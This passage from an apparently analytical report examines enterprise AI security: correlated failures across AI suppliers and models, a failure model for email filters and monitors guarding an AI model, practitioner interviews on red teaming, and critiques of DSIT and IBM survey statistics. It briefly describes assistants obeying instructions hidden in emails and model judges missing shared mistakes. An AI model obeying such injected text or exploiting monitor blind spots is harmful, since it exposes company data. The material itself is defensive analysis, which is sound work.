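Whether other companies fail at the same time may make little difference to an individual company. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year. If they all use different suppliers, about ten will have a breach each year. If they share a supplier and the breach would come through that supplier, none will have one in most years, but in about one year in 100 all 1,000 will. Each company's risk is the same in both cases, but an insurer or a government would much prefer ten breaches a year. That is why Geer and colleagues addressed their 50% limit to governments, and why a customer has little reason to adopt it voluntarily.

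*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared tool can do harm even when nothing breaks. In the model, two companies hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's more accurate ranking. The companies then hire in random order. If both use the vendor, the second to hire gets the second name on the same list. If they rank separately, the second company often gets the first choice from its own independent ranking. In some cases, each company does better by using the vendor whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

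Companies securing their systems aren't competing for the same candidates, so this is only an analogy. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved for a more general model that the companies' best possible combined result is at most twice what they get when each pursues its own interest. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) Their proof requires every source of advice to be more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If there is no limit on how far a source can violate this condition, there is no limit on the loss either. That exception matters more in security than in hiring, because attackers look for the cases that a shared tool reliably gets wrong.

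### Different suppliers can make the same mistake

A second supplier helps only if its product fails on different occasions from the first. Engineers once hoped to guarantee this by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working without contact, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

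In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes bigger than the smallest circle that contains them.

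Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and any two good programs could outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. A customer who had bought only from OpenAI would have had fewer failures than the average voting group, but would have needed to know beforehand which supplier to choose.

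*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study, covering 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among three or five programs achieved only 43% or 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Using different models is therefore worthwhile, though their failures are not fully independent.

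Language models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection. The models are now old, so the percentages may have changed.

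This matters to a company that uses one model to check another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge accepts wrong answers when it makes the same mistake, and that some judges overrated models from their own company in particular. It is sensible to choose a checker from another supplier, and better still to test whether the two models fail on the same attacks.

### How much is a second supplier worth?

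A simple model of common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once, lets us compare these arguments. Suppose a company has a filter to keep malicious emails away from its AI assistant and a monitor to stop the assistant from sending data out. An attack succeeds only if both fail. Each fails against a fraction p of attacks, and a fraction β (beta) of those failures have a cause that disables both safeguards, such as a stolen administrator account or a trick that fools the AI model they both use.

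The shared cause disables both in βp of attacks. Each safeguard also fails by itself in (1−β)p of attacks. These separate failures are independent, so they coincide in ((1−β)p)² of attacks. Adding the two gives:

P(both safeguards fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

The result is approximate because it counts the few attacks in which both things happen twice.

If each of two safeguards misses 10% of attacks (p) and 20% of those misses have a shared cause (β), both miss 2% of attacks through the shared cause and 0.64% by coincidence, so about 2.6% of attacks succeed. If the safeguards were fully independent, 1% would succeed. A second supplier can therefore stop at most about 1.6 more attacks in every hundred. But connecting two suppliers' products can open a new gap, such as an overly broad permission or an alert that reaches nobody. If such gaps let in more than about 1.6% of attacks, the company is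 better off with one supplier.

The answer is very sensitive to the numbers, which are all invented here:

| One supplier | Two suppliers | Attacks that succeed, before any new gap | Gap that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10%, β = 20% | p = 10%, β = 0 | 2.64% against 1.00% | 1.64% |
| p = 10%, β = 20% | p = 10%, β = 10% | 2.64% against 1.81% | 0.83% |
| p = 5%, β = 20% | p = 10%, β = 0 | 1.16% against 1.00% | 0.16% |
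| p = 10%, β = 50% | p = 10%, β = 10% | 5.25% against 1.81% | 3.44% |

The second row is more realistic than the first because different suppliers' products also share some faults. It leaves half as much room for error as the first. In the third row, the single supplier's experts have halved the failure rate of each safeguard, which leaves almost no case for diversity. In the last row, the single supplier's products depend so heavily on one another that a second supplier is worth having even if the connection between the two suppliers' products is rather messy.

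Shared causes also matter more as safeguards improve. If p falls to 1% and β stays at 20%, the shared safeguards fail together about twenty times as often as independent ones would. Diversity therefore removes the largest share of the remaining risk in organisations whose safeguards are already very good. Those organisations are also more likely to have people who can connect two products properly.

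This reasoning applies only when an attacker has to get past both safeguards. If half the staff use Copilot and the other half use Claude, an attacker who wants the company's files needs only one of the assistants to fail. With p = 10%, that happens in 19% of attacks if their failures are independent, and in about 17% if β is 20%. Diversity therefore makes a break-in more likely than the 10% chance with a single assistant, which was also Schneier's objection. Having two suppliers still helps the company keep working, since an outage at one leaves half the staff with an assistant.

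The model also assumes that both safeguards are equally good, that all successful attacks do the same damage and that attackers don't adapt. The last assumption is the least realistic. In *Re: Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity*, a post to a security mailing list, Cowan (2003) warned against borrowing too freely from engineering, where faults are random and independent, because security has to defeat an intelligent adversary. Once attackers learn which weakness two safeguards share, they will use it more often, so a β measured from last year's attacks is probably too low.

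To estimate p and β, a company could run the same attacks against both safeguards and count how often each fails and how often they fail together. About 1,000 attacks on each arrangement would usually be enough to distinguish a success rate of 2.6% from one of 1%. The gap is harder to measure because it requires records of how many attacks came in through connections between products and of how many there were in total, which incident reports rarely include. A survey of executives, such as the one by IBM and Palo Alto Networks, can't provide either number.

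Testing is also impractical for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failure rates are extremely low, no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently. A company can test its own email filter in an afternoon, but has no comparable way to measure how often an attacker will take over its supplier's central account system.

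## What interviews with practitioners show about staffing and ownership

In interviews, practitioners can explain how they divide the work of securing AI systems and why they leave some of it undone. An engineer who never tested a model against attackers can say whether nobody asked for a test, the deadline was too close, or everyone assumed the supplier had done it. Each of these causes needs a different remedy, but a count of untested models wouldn't distinguish them. Interviews can't measure how often safeguards fail, which a company needs to know when choosing between one supplier and two.

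Interviews are a poor way to measure how common a problem is. Researchers usually talk to 20 or 30 people who were reachable and agreed to take part. If 15 of 20 have had no security training, it doesn't follow that 75% of engineers have had none. Interviews also can't show that a practice works. A manager may credit a weekly review with preventing breaches, but can't compare the company with an identical one that has no review. And people may describe what they are supposed to do instead of what they do.

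### Early studies

The early research was done before chatbots were common at work and dealt mostly with machine-learning models that make predictions or sort images. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all of whom worked at Microsoft, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. In some small organisations, the same person did both jobs.

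Only 5 of the 28 organisations said they had working knowledge of attacks on models, and only 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem. In the detailed results, 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools, although the paper's introduction says 25 of 28. One security analyst, busy with deceptive emails and malware, thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

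Many security analysts assumed that free machine-learning toolkits from companies such as Google had been tested against these attacks. Ten of the 28 organisations interviewed rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to make it robust. Customers were therefore leaving security to their suppliers well before today's integrated stacks existed. Most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields, including ten in cybersecurity, so ordinary companies were probably no better prepared.

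*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey of 83 practitioners rather than interviews. The survey described four attacks, and 24% of respondents had heard of none of them. Yet 65% called the security of their models important or very important, and those who thought it more important knew no more about it. Awareness rose with years of experience in machine learning (a moderate correlation of 0.36), but not with academic education or the size of the employer. The invitation mentioned security and nobody was paid, so the survey probably attracted people who were more interested in security than most.

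These figures are from 2020 or earlier and say little about awareness today. The reasons for the ignorance may have lasted longer.

### Who owns the security of a model

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) looked for those reasons in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, whom they recruited through the freelancing site Upwork without mentioning security. Nearly half didn't know about attacks on models, and only one had put a defence in place.

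The participants mostly learned what their projects, degrees or compliance rules required, which almost never included attacks on models. Their employers' security courses covered things like not leaving passwords on sticky notes. Several participants thought of security as someone else's subject, and one considered it and computer science "completely separate fields".

Companies had also not made clear who was responsible for defending models. Machine-learning teams rarely talked to security teams or to the machine-learning teams working on other parts of the same system. The work can go undone because the security team doesn't understand the statistical model, the model's builders consider its defence a security problem, and each team can reasonably assume the other is handling it.

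*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide in an online survey of only 12 professionals. Those with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, whereas a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. This evidence is very weak, because ten of the 12 had worked with machine learning, which left only two people to compare them with. The machine learning result also narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (a p-value of 0.056 against 0.05), so one different answer might have reversed the conclusion.

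For the academic half of the study, Kakkad and colleagues built two exercises about poisoning a model's training data and tried them with students at Carnegie Mellon University. The exercises interested the students, but that doesn't show that the students would be better at securing a system at work.

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account from the security side. The researchers interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks and respond to them, at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Participants sketched how they would use language models in their work, criticised their own sketches and rated five risks that the researchers had chosen. The researchers also recorded whether each claim came from experience or was a prediction. The study is mainly about security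 staff using AI, and only partly about securing a company's AI systems. Models have improved since the first interviews, so participants' opinions of what models can do are probably more out of date than their accounts of how their organisations work.

Many participants admitted that they didn't understand the models. One engineer used them every day but was "not really sure what they do in the background". A chief information security officer asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible if a model made a mistake. The officer added that customers whose files had been locked by ransomware would want accountability and wouldn't care about the technology.

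A manager predicted that responsibility could also shift to the model without anyone deciding that it should. Staff might skip one check because the model has been right so far, then skip more, until the model is making decisions that nobody meant to give it. Written policy may not prevent this. Another security chief reported that employees had forwarded company data to their private email so they could paste it into ChatGPT.

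Naming an owner, as the Cloud Security Alliance recommends, would settle who has to answer for a mistake, but it wouldn't give that person both kinds of knowledge. For example, a company might run 200 test emails with hidden instructions after a model update. Security staff know what an attacker would want from the mailbox, and the assistant's builders know how text from an email reaches the model. Either group alone would probably write a worse test. The owner therefore needs enough authority to take time from both teams, and somebody has to schedule that time.

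### Training and support

Many more researchers have studied "responsible AI", which includes fairness, transparency and privacy as well as security. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners, published from 2019 to August 2025. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft.

More than 120 of the studies reported that even people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise or training for it. More than 120 also reported weak support from employers, including too few staff, too little time and pressure to launch. Practitioners often worked beyond their formal roles to keep up, and many studies linked understaffing to burnout. Start-ups had more difficulty than large companies. These figures count studies, so they don't measure what share of companies have these problems. About 80% of the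 studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included any from Asia.

The review also found improvement. Before 2023, responsible-AI work often depended on a few enthusiasts, but later studies describe dedicated roles and routine procedures. Most of this evidence compares different people in different years, but Deng and colleagues cite Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

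Better tools didn't remove the need for training. Deng and colleagues describe a case in which data scientists trusted charts meant to explain a model's behaviour without fully understanding them, and found reasons to accept behaviour that should have looked suspicious. In another case they describe, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing which ones suited their case. A company that buys a security dashboard without training anyone to read it could easily make the same mistakes.

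The reviewed studies recommend university courses, company training, mentoring and groups where colleagues teach each other. They do not show which of these works best, because 106 of the 161 studies relied mainly on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Mink and colleagues found that almost none of their participants had tested a model against attackers before releasing it. Since practitioners learn what their projects require, a company could try the inexpensive step of requiring such a test before release. Several participants became interested in the subject as soon as the interviewer explained it.

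### A central team or embedded specialists

A company can put its AI security specialists in one central team or in the teams that build and run AI systems. None of these studies compares the results of the two arrangements, so companies have only indirect evidence for choosing between them.

The case for embedding specialists is that people learn from the colleagues around them. Mink and colleagues' participants relied on colleagues to recommend courses, explain difficult papers and suggest features. Only one of the 21, who worked in defence, had colleagues with expertise in both security and machine learning. Mink and colleagues also cite a survey of app developers in which the involvement of security experts was a key factor in more frequent security updates. Fewer than a quarter of those developers had access to such an expert. (Companies that involve experts may be more careful in other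 ways too, so the experts may not deserve all the credit.)

Working closely with developers has a drawback for specialists whose job is to find faults. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with those who did. A university researcher told them that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines as the training and become less creative. But some testers who worked closely with developers could tell them where a fault was and how to fix it.

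*SecMLOps* (2026) proposes including security specialists in data and software teams, while a separate security role runs assessments, monitors systems and leads the response to incidents. Although this is a design rather than a finding, it fits the evidence fairly well. Decisions about permissions and data come up every week, and a specialist who sits with the developers is more likely to hear about them. Red teaming happens less often and benefits from being done by people outside the development team.

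A small company may have one person doing all of this. It could hire outside testers, but they aren't necessarily independent, as two of Ren and colleagues' participants found.

### Whether anyone fixes what red teams find

Both of those participants were outsourced red teamers. One said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the defending team should win, to avoid trouble later. The other was testing weather-prediction software. His team's fake disaster reports pleased managers, who thought they might make good publicity. The team later got into the system behind the software and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The defenders could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's basic design. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

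Ren and colleagues trace much of this resistance to timing. Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and a late launch, so the people who receive it have good reason to resist it.

Red teamers also tended to have less standing than the people whose work they tested. On one government project, six junior testers tested the work of 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One outside expert said a manager had told testers to avoid attacks already described online, because the engineers would have fixed those. It would have been more useful to test whether the engineers had fixed them.

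Ren and colleagues mostly heard the testers' side, and more than half of their participants had been doing this work for less than a year. Much of the work also concerned harmful content, such as banned words and pornography, where a company may worry more about regulators than attackers. The study gives a believable explanation of how a company could pay for red teaming and end up no safer, but it can't show how often companies bury findings.

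Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teaming is only for show unless the organisation tracks each finding, ranks it by risk, fixes it and checks that the fix hasn't caused a new problem. They don't support this with interviews or trials. They also accept that a company needn't fix everything. That is sensible, but someone senior, ideally someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date, should have to record why a flaw is staying open and when the company will look at it again.

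Customers of a large supplier are often in the same position as the defenders of the weather software. If they discover that an assistant obeys instructions hidden in emails, they can restrict it, but only the supplier can change the model. They should agree with the supplier beforehand on where to report such faults and how soon to expect an answer.

### Skills to keep when a supplier runs the system

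An integrated vendor stack is most attractive to organisations that lack the skills to connect products themselves. Thurner and colleagues found many reasons to want one. An engineer told them that many customers had bought security products that didn't work well together, were badly configured or had never been switched on. An analyst thought it would be "disproportionate" for his team to train its own model, which left ready-made products as the realistic choice. One security chief praised AI features built into vendors' security tools, such as Microsoft Security Copilot. His own tool wrote searches of the security logs for him, which he found helpful "because I don't need any technical knowledge".

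The supplier's tool is convenient, but a company that relies on it might lose the skill of searching logs without it. Someone will need that skill if the tool breaks down or is itself under suspicion.

The evidence that AI is already eroding skills is mixed. One analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study expected security teams to become unable to function without language models, and asked, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" The researchers classed this as a prediction. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports interviews with software developers who use AI coding assistants. Some said they had thought less deliberately about security since they began using the tools, some said they paid more attention to it, and others saw no change. Some also relied on their team's procedures to catch problems instead of looking for them themselves. A skills test would be more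 convincing than these reports, because people are not very good judges of their own skills.

Some of Thurner and colleagues' participants thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, although others found models most useful for beginners. If a model takes over the routine work that beginners learn from, a company may eventually run short of experts to check it. But one large company in the study was using a language model to train new analysts, and its security chief said they became productive much faster.

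A company that rents its AI still needs people who know what is normal in its own business, even if it doesn't need to know how to train a model or patch the servers that run it. A manager in Thurner and colleagues' study described a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft. Only the company could know that they were backups, so a supplier's model would make the same mistake until someone gave it that information. An employee who had never learned the backup schedule might also believe the alert.

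The company also needs someone who can check permissions. A red teamer in the same study found a misconfigured Copilot that gave him access to every employee's salary. The customer remains responsible for file permissions, no matter how much of its security it buys from one supplier.

Testing and incident response are harder to keep up because a company may go months without needing them. Someone should be able to run a set of malicious emails through the assistant after an update and judge the results. Someone should also know how to disable the assistant's tools, revoke its access tokens and get its records from the supplier. One red teamer wanted written procedures for responding to attacks on language models. These would help a tired employee respond to an attack at night, if they had used the procedures before.

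Two people should be able to do each of these jobs, in case one is ill or leaves. The company can test this by rehearsing an incident with the supplier's AI tools switched off. If the staff can't work out which files the assistant opened on a given day, the company has lost a skill it still needs.

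## What organisations report in surveys

Interviews suggest why companies leave AI security work undone, and large surveys can estimate how many do. Survey percentages are easy to misread unless the reader knows who answered, what they were asked and which group the percentage is a share of. Several of the most quoted figures on AI security describe only organisations that had just suffered a breach, and companies that sell security products paid for those surveys.

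### AI in British businesses

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) has the best sample. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned it with the Home Office. The research company Ipsos picked businesses at random from a commercial database and asked each for the senior person most responsible for cyber security. It interviewed 2,112 businesses between 11 August and 12 December 2025, nearly all by telephone. The survey excluded sole traders and all public-sector organisations except schools, colleges and universities.

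Ipsos asked organisations which of several statements best described their use of AI tools, "at any level and for any task". Among businesses, 21% had adopted some tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it, a total of 31%. Another 19% might adopt AI but had no active plans, and 45% said it wasn't relevant to them.

Only the 31% were asked whether they had "specific cyber security practices or processes in place" to manage the risks of AI. Of these, 24% said yes, 38% said no but that they might within 12 months, and 31% said no and had no plans. DSIT describes the 38% as planning to introduce such practices, but according to its technical report, they agreed only that they "may" do so.

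In every 100 businesses surveyed, 21 had adopted AI and about 7 had specific practices for it (24% of the 31 that were using AI or thinking about it). Some of those 7 may only have been thinking about using AI, so at most about 35% of adopters had such practices. At least 65% of adopters either lacked them or didn't know whether they had any.

The word "specific" also affects how companies answer. A company that reviews its file permissions and requires a second step at login is protecting its AI assistant, but it could truthfully answer no because these measures aren't specific to AI, while another company could answer yes because of one line in its staff handbook.

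Larger businesses use AI more. Among medium-sized businesses (50 to 249 employees), 39% had adopted some AI tools, compared with 45% of large ones. Ipsos surveyed only 155 large businesses, too few to be confident that they use AI more than medium-sized ones. DSIT's release doesn't break down the 24% by size, and businesses with fewer than ten employees dominate that figure because they make up 81% of British employers. Large businesses probably have AI practices more often, since they are much more likely to have done other security work. For instance, 72% had assessed their cyber risks in the past year, compared with 30% of all businesses.

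The survey probably undercounts AI use. In the smallest businesses, Ipsos often spoke to the owner or chief executive, who knows which tools the company has adopted but not necessarily what a colleague pastes into a chatbot. Some of the 45% who called AI irrelevant may well have staff who use it every week. The answers are also a year old.

Ipsos completed interviews with only 7% of the businesses it tried, or 13% after allowing for unusable phone numbers and ineligible businesses. The comparable figure in the 2020 survey was 27%. DSIT puts the margin of error at up to 2.6 percentage points for a question that every business answered. For the question about AI practices, which fewer than a third answered, it is probably about four points. These margins don't account for differences between businesses that took part and those that didn't. If businesses that neglect security are less willing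 to discuss it, the 24% figure is too high.

### Trusting an established supplier

Ipsos also asked businesses what part security plays when they buy new software. The most common answer, at 38%, was that they buy from established or large companies, feel protected, and so don't treat security as a major concern. Only 22% considered security to a large extent, compared with 69% of large businesses. Formal reviews of the risks from immediate suppliers had been done by 15% of businesses and 48% of large ones.

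The 38% is the closest the survey comes to measuring how many customers leave security to their vendor, although the question covered all software, not only AI. The answer also combines two statements, so a respondent could have chosen it because the company buys from well-known suppliers, without feeling especially protected.

Trusting a large supplier can be sensible for a shop with eight employees and nobody who can evaluate a product. But some security work, such as setting file permissions, stays with the customer whoever the supplier is.

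Reviewing a product doesn't help much if nobody acts on the review. In a follow-up interview, someone at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business said it had adopted a new customer-management system even after they pointed out that the system didn't support multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

### What organisations report after a breach

IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes a yearly study of what data breaches cost, based on interviews by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. For the *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, Ponemon conducted 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* covers 602 organisations and the following 12 months. Both studies span 16 countries and regions.

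Ponemon chose the organisations by judgement, not at random, and recruits a different set each year. IBM says margins of error cannot be applied to the results, and believes the 2025 sample leaned towards organisations with more mature security programmes. IBM prints very few of the survey questions. The table also includes 2026 figures from *Policy without control* (2026), an analysis by ComplexDiscovery, a publication for legal and data professionals.

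| What breached organisations reported | 2025 | 2026 | Share of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security incident on an AI model or application | 13% | 21% | All |
| Lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% | Those with such an incident |
| No AI governance policy at all | 41% | 35% | All |
| Policy still in development | 22% | 33% | All |
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% | In 2025, those with a finished policy |
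| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% | In 2025, those with a finished policy |
| Testing AI with simulated attacks | 22% | 25% | In 2025, those with a finished policy |
| Governance and security teams coordinate | Not asked | 19% | Not clear |
| Incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% | All |

IBM adds the third and fourth rows together to report that 63% of organisations lacked a governance policy in 2025 and 68% in 2026. The rise is poor evidence that companies are getting worse because, as ComplexDiscovery points out, fewer organisations had no policy at all and more were writing one. The 68% is still a fair description of their position in 2026, since an unfinished policy doesn't protect anyone. The 2025 report also puts the share of organisations with no policies or processes to mitigate AI risk at 87%, which doesn't fit with its own 63%.

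The approval figures need even more care, because the 45% in 2025 was a share of only the organisations with a finished policy, which were 37% of the sample. About 17% of all organisations surveyed therefore reported strict approval. Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) compares the 45% with the 38% as if both were shares of all organisations. If IBM calculated both figures the same way, the share of all organisations reporting strict approval fell from about 17% to 12%. If the 38% is a share of all organisations, that share more than doubled. The first reading is more likely, but it amounts to a fall from roughly 100 organisations to 73. Two random samples would rarely differ that much by chance, but Ponemon's samples weren't random, so the fall may only reflect which organisations it recruited.

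The 19% for coordination comes from a question that let respondents choose several practices from a list. Respondents who didn't choose coordination may have forgotten it, or may work in an organisation where one person does both jobs. IBM warns that poor coordination could cause blind spots and slow responses to incidents. This is plausible and fits what Mink and colleagues heard from machine-learning engineers who rarely talked to security staff, but the 19% figure doesn't measure the effects of poor coordination.

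### Whether missing access controls explain AI incidents

IBM's 2026 study found that 92% of the organisations with an AI incident, about 116 of 126, lacked proper AI access controls. ComplexDiscovery describes these controls as multi-factor authentication and role-based access, applied to the models themselves. The 2025 figure was 97%, or all but two or three of 78 organisations, so the drop could easily be chance.

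The 92% figure is informative only when compared with the share of companies that lack these controls but had no AI incident, out of all companies without an incident. If the two shares are similar, the figure is not evidence that missing controls cause AI incidents.

Suppose 100 companies have an AI incident and 10,000 similar companies don't. Of the 100, 92 lacked the controls and 8 had them. The odds of lacking them were therefore 92 to 8, or 11.5. If a share p of the other companies also lack them, the odds for those companies are p to 1 − p. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

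odds ratio = 11.5 ÷ (p ÷ (1 − p))

When incidents are rare, as in this example, the odds ratio is close to how many times more likely an incident is without the controls than with them. An odds ratio of 1 means an incident is equally likely with or without the controls.

| Companies without an incident that lack the controls | Incidents among companies lacking them | Incidents among companies with them | Odds ratio |
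|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92 of 6,092 (1.5%) | 8 of 4,008 (0.2%) | 7.7 |
| 90% | 92 of 9,092 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,008 (0.8%) | 1.3 |
| 95% | 92 of 9,592 (1.0%) | 8 of 508 (1.6%) | 0.6 |

In the first row, a company without the controls is more than seven times as likely to have an incident as a company with them. In the second row, the controls make little difference. In the third, companies with the controls have incidents more often than companies without them. All three rows are consistent with IBM's 92%.

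IBM can't tell which row is closest to the truth, because its study included only organisations that had a breach. It left out companies that used AI all year without one, whether they had excellent controls or were lucky.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) allows a partial comparison, because it also reports that 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. If this figure and the 92% come from the same question, about half of the organisations that had a breach but no AI incident lacked the controls. The odds ratio would then be about 11, which is a strong association. However, the 92% lacked "proper" controls, while the 40% used access controls of some kind. An organisation whose controls had just failed might well say that it used them and that they weren't proper. If many did, the two figures can't be compared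 and the odds ratio is meaningless.

Even if the questions match, the comparison group is wrong, because it consists of organisations that had some other kind of breach. Their AI controls may be weaker or stronger than those of companies with no breach. Organisations that use AI heavily also have more opportunities for an AI incident than those that barely use it.

DSIT surveyed businesses with and without breaches, but simply comparing them would also be misleading, because it would suggest that two-factor authentication attracts attackers. Of large businesses, 90% require two-factor authentication somewhere and 69% reported a breach or attack in the past year. Among businesses with fewer than ten employees, the figures are 43% and 42%. Large businesses receive more attacks and probably notice more of them, and DSIT counts even a fraudulent email that no one opened. A useful comparison would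 take companies of similar size that use AI in similar ways, record their controls at the start and count the incidents that follow.

Access controls still matter, since an assistant can't leak a file it can't open. But the 92% figure doesn't show how many incidents better controls would prevent, so a company can't use it to decide whether to spend more on them or on something else.

### Shadow AI

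In IBM's 2025 study, 20% of organisations said they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, 69% said they hadn't and 11% weren't sure. In 2026, the share reporting such an incident rose to 43%. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could partly reflect a different mix of organisations. It is also consistent with staff using more AI.

Organisations can report only the incidents they recognise. In 2025 about 13% of the sample had a finished AI policy that included regular audits for unapproved tools, so many of the 69% who reported no incident may never have looked. If organisations look harder from one year to the next, reported incidents will rise even if staff behaviour stays the same. Fewer of those asked reported regular audits in 2026, which is some evidence against this explanation for a rise. However, organisations can also notice shadow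 AI in other ways, and ComplexDiscovery suggests examining network traffic, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions.

The base rate is missing here too. If staff at nearly every company use unapproved AI, its involvement in 43% of breached organisations may be unremarkable. IBM asked whether the incident involved shadow AI, so the answers don't establish whether the incident would have happened anyway.

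IBM gives two different costs for shadow AI in 2025. The larger, $670,000, is the difference in average breach cost between organisations with a high level of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and those with little or none ($4.07 million). The smaller, about $200,000, is the difference between the average cost of breaches involving shadow AI ($4.63 million) and the average for all breaches ($4.44 million). By the second method, the difference in 2026 was about $400,000. These are differences between groups of organisations, and IBM acknowledges that its analysis leaves out organisational characteristics. For example, a company with 50,000 employees will probably have more shadow AI than one with 500, and its breaches will probably cost more for many other reasons.

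### Open and proprietary models

In 2026, IBM found similar rates of security incidents for open-source models, which anyone can download, and proprietary models from outside vendors. It concluded that how a company manages and secures its AI matters more than whether it builds or buys it.

The conclusion may be right, but it is hard to prove with data like the 2025 figures. Of the organisations with an AI incident that year, 29% said the AI was a vendor's online service, 19% a vendor's product running on their own premises, 26% an open-source model and 26% a model trained in-house. These are shares of incidents, so they depend on how many organisations use each type. If vendors' online services had four times as many users as open-source models but about the same number of incidents, an organisation using an open-source model would be about four times as likely to have one. IBM's 2025 report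 doesn't give the number of organisations using each type. The groups are also very small, with about 15 to 23 organisations each.

These categories also do not distinguish an integrated vendor stack from an assembled system. Copilot and Claude are both online services from a vendor, so the 29% would include both a company that buys everything from Microsoft and one that connects Claude to its Microsoft mail.

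### Integrated security platforms

The main survey evidence for integration comes from IBM and Palo Alto Networks, a large security company. Between July and September 2024, IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 executives in 18 countries and 21 industries (IBM, 2025). The executives' organisations had an average of 83 security products from 29 vendors, and 52% of the executives called complexity the biggest obstacle to their security operations.

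IBM used survey answers to build a "platformization index" of how far each organisation had moved its security tools onto a unified platform. *Capturing the cybersecurity dividend* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2025) reports that organisations on a platform detected incidents 72 days sooner on average and contained them 84 days sooner. They also reported a 101% return on their security spending, compared with 28% for organisations that hadn't adopted platforms. Four in five executives without a platform said their security staff couldn't deal effectively with the number of threats, compared with one in five executives with a platform.

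The results are in the expected direction, because having one set of records and fewer connections should make incidents easier to spot. IBM's 2025 breach study found a difference in the same direction, with breaches costing an average of $4.78 million at organisations with highly complex security systems and $4.04 million at those with little or no such complexity. A team struggling with 83 products would very likely gain at least something from having fewer.

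The size of the benefit is much harder to believe. If platform users contain incidents 84 days sooner, everyone else must take more than 84 days on average. Yet in IBM's 2025 breach study, organisations took an average of 60 days to contain a breach after finding it, and those that used no AI or automation in their security took 72. The two studies may define an incident or its containment differently, or the executives may have been guessing.

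Companies that buy platforms may also have been better at security beforehand. Suppose that strong security teams contain an incident in 40 days and weak ones in 180, and that a platform makes no difference to either. Suppose also that there are equal numbers of strong and weak teams, and that 80% of the strong ones buy a platform but only 20% of the weak ones do. Platform users then average 68 days (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 180) and the rest average 152, a gap of 84 days, the same as in the survey.

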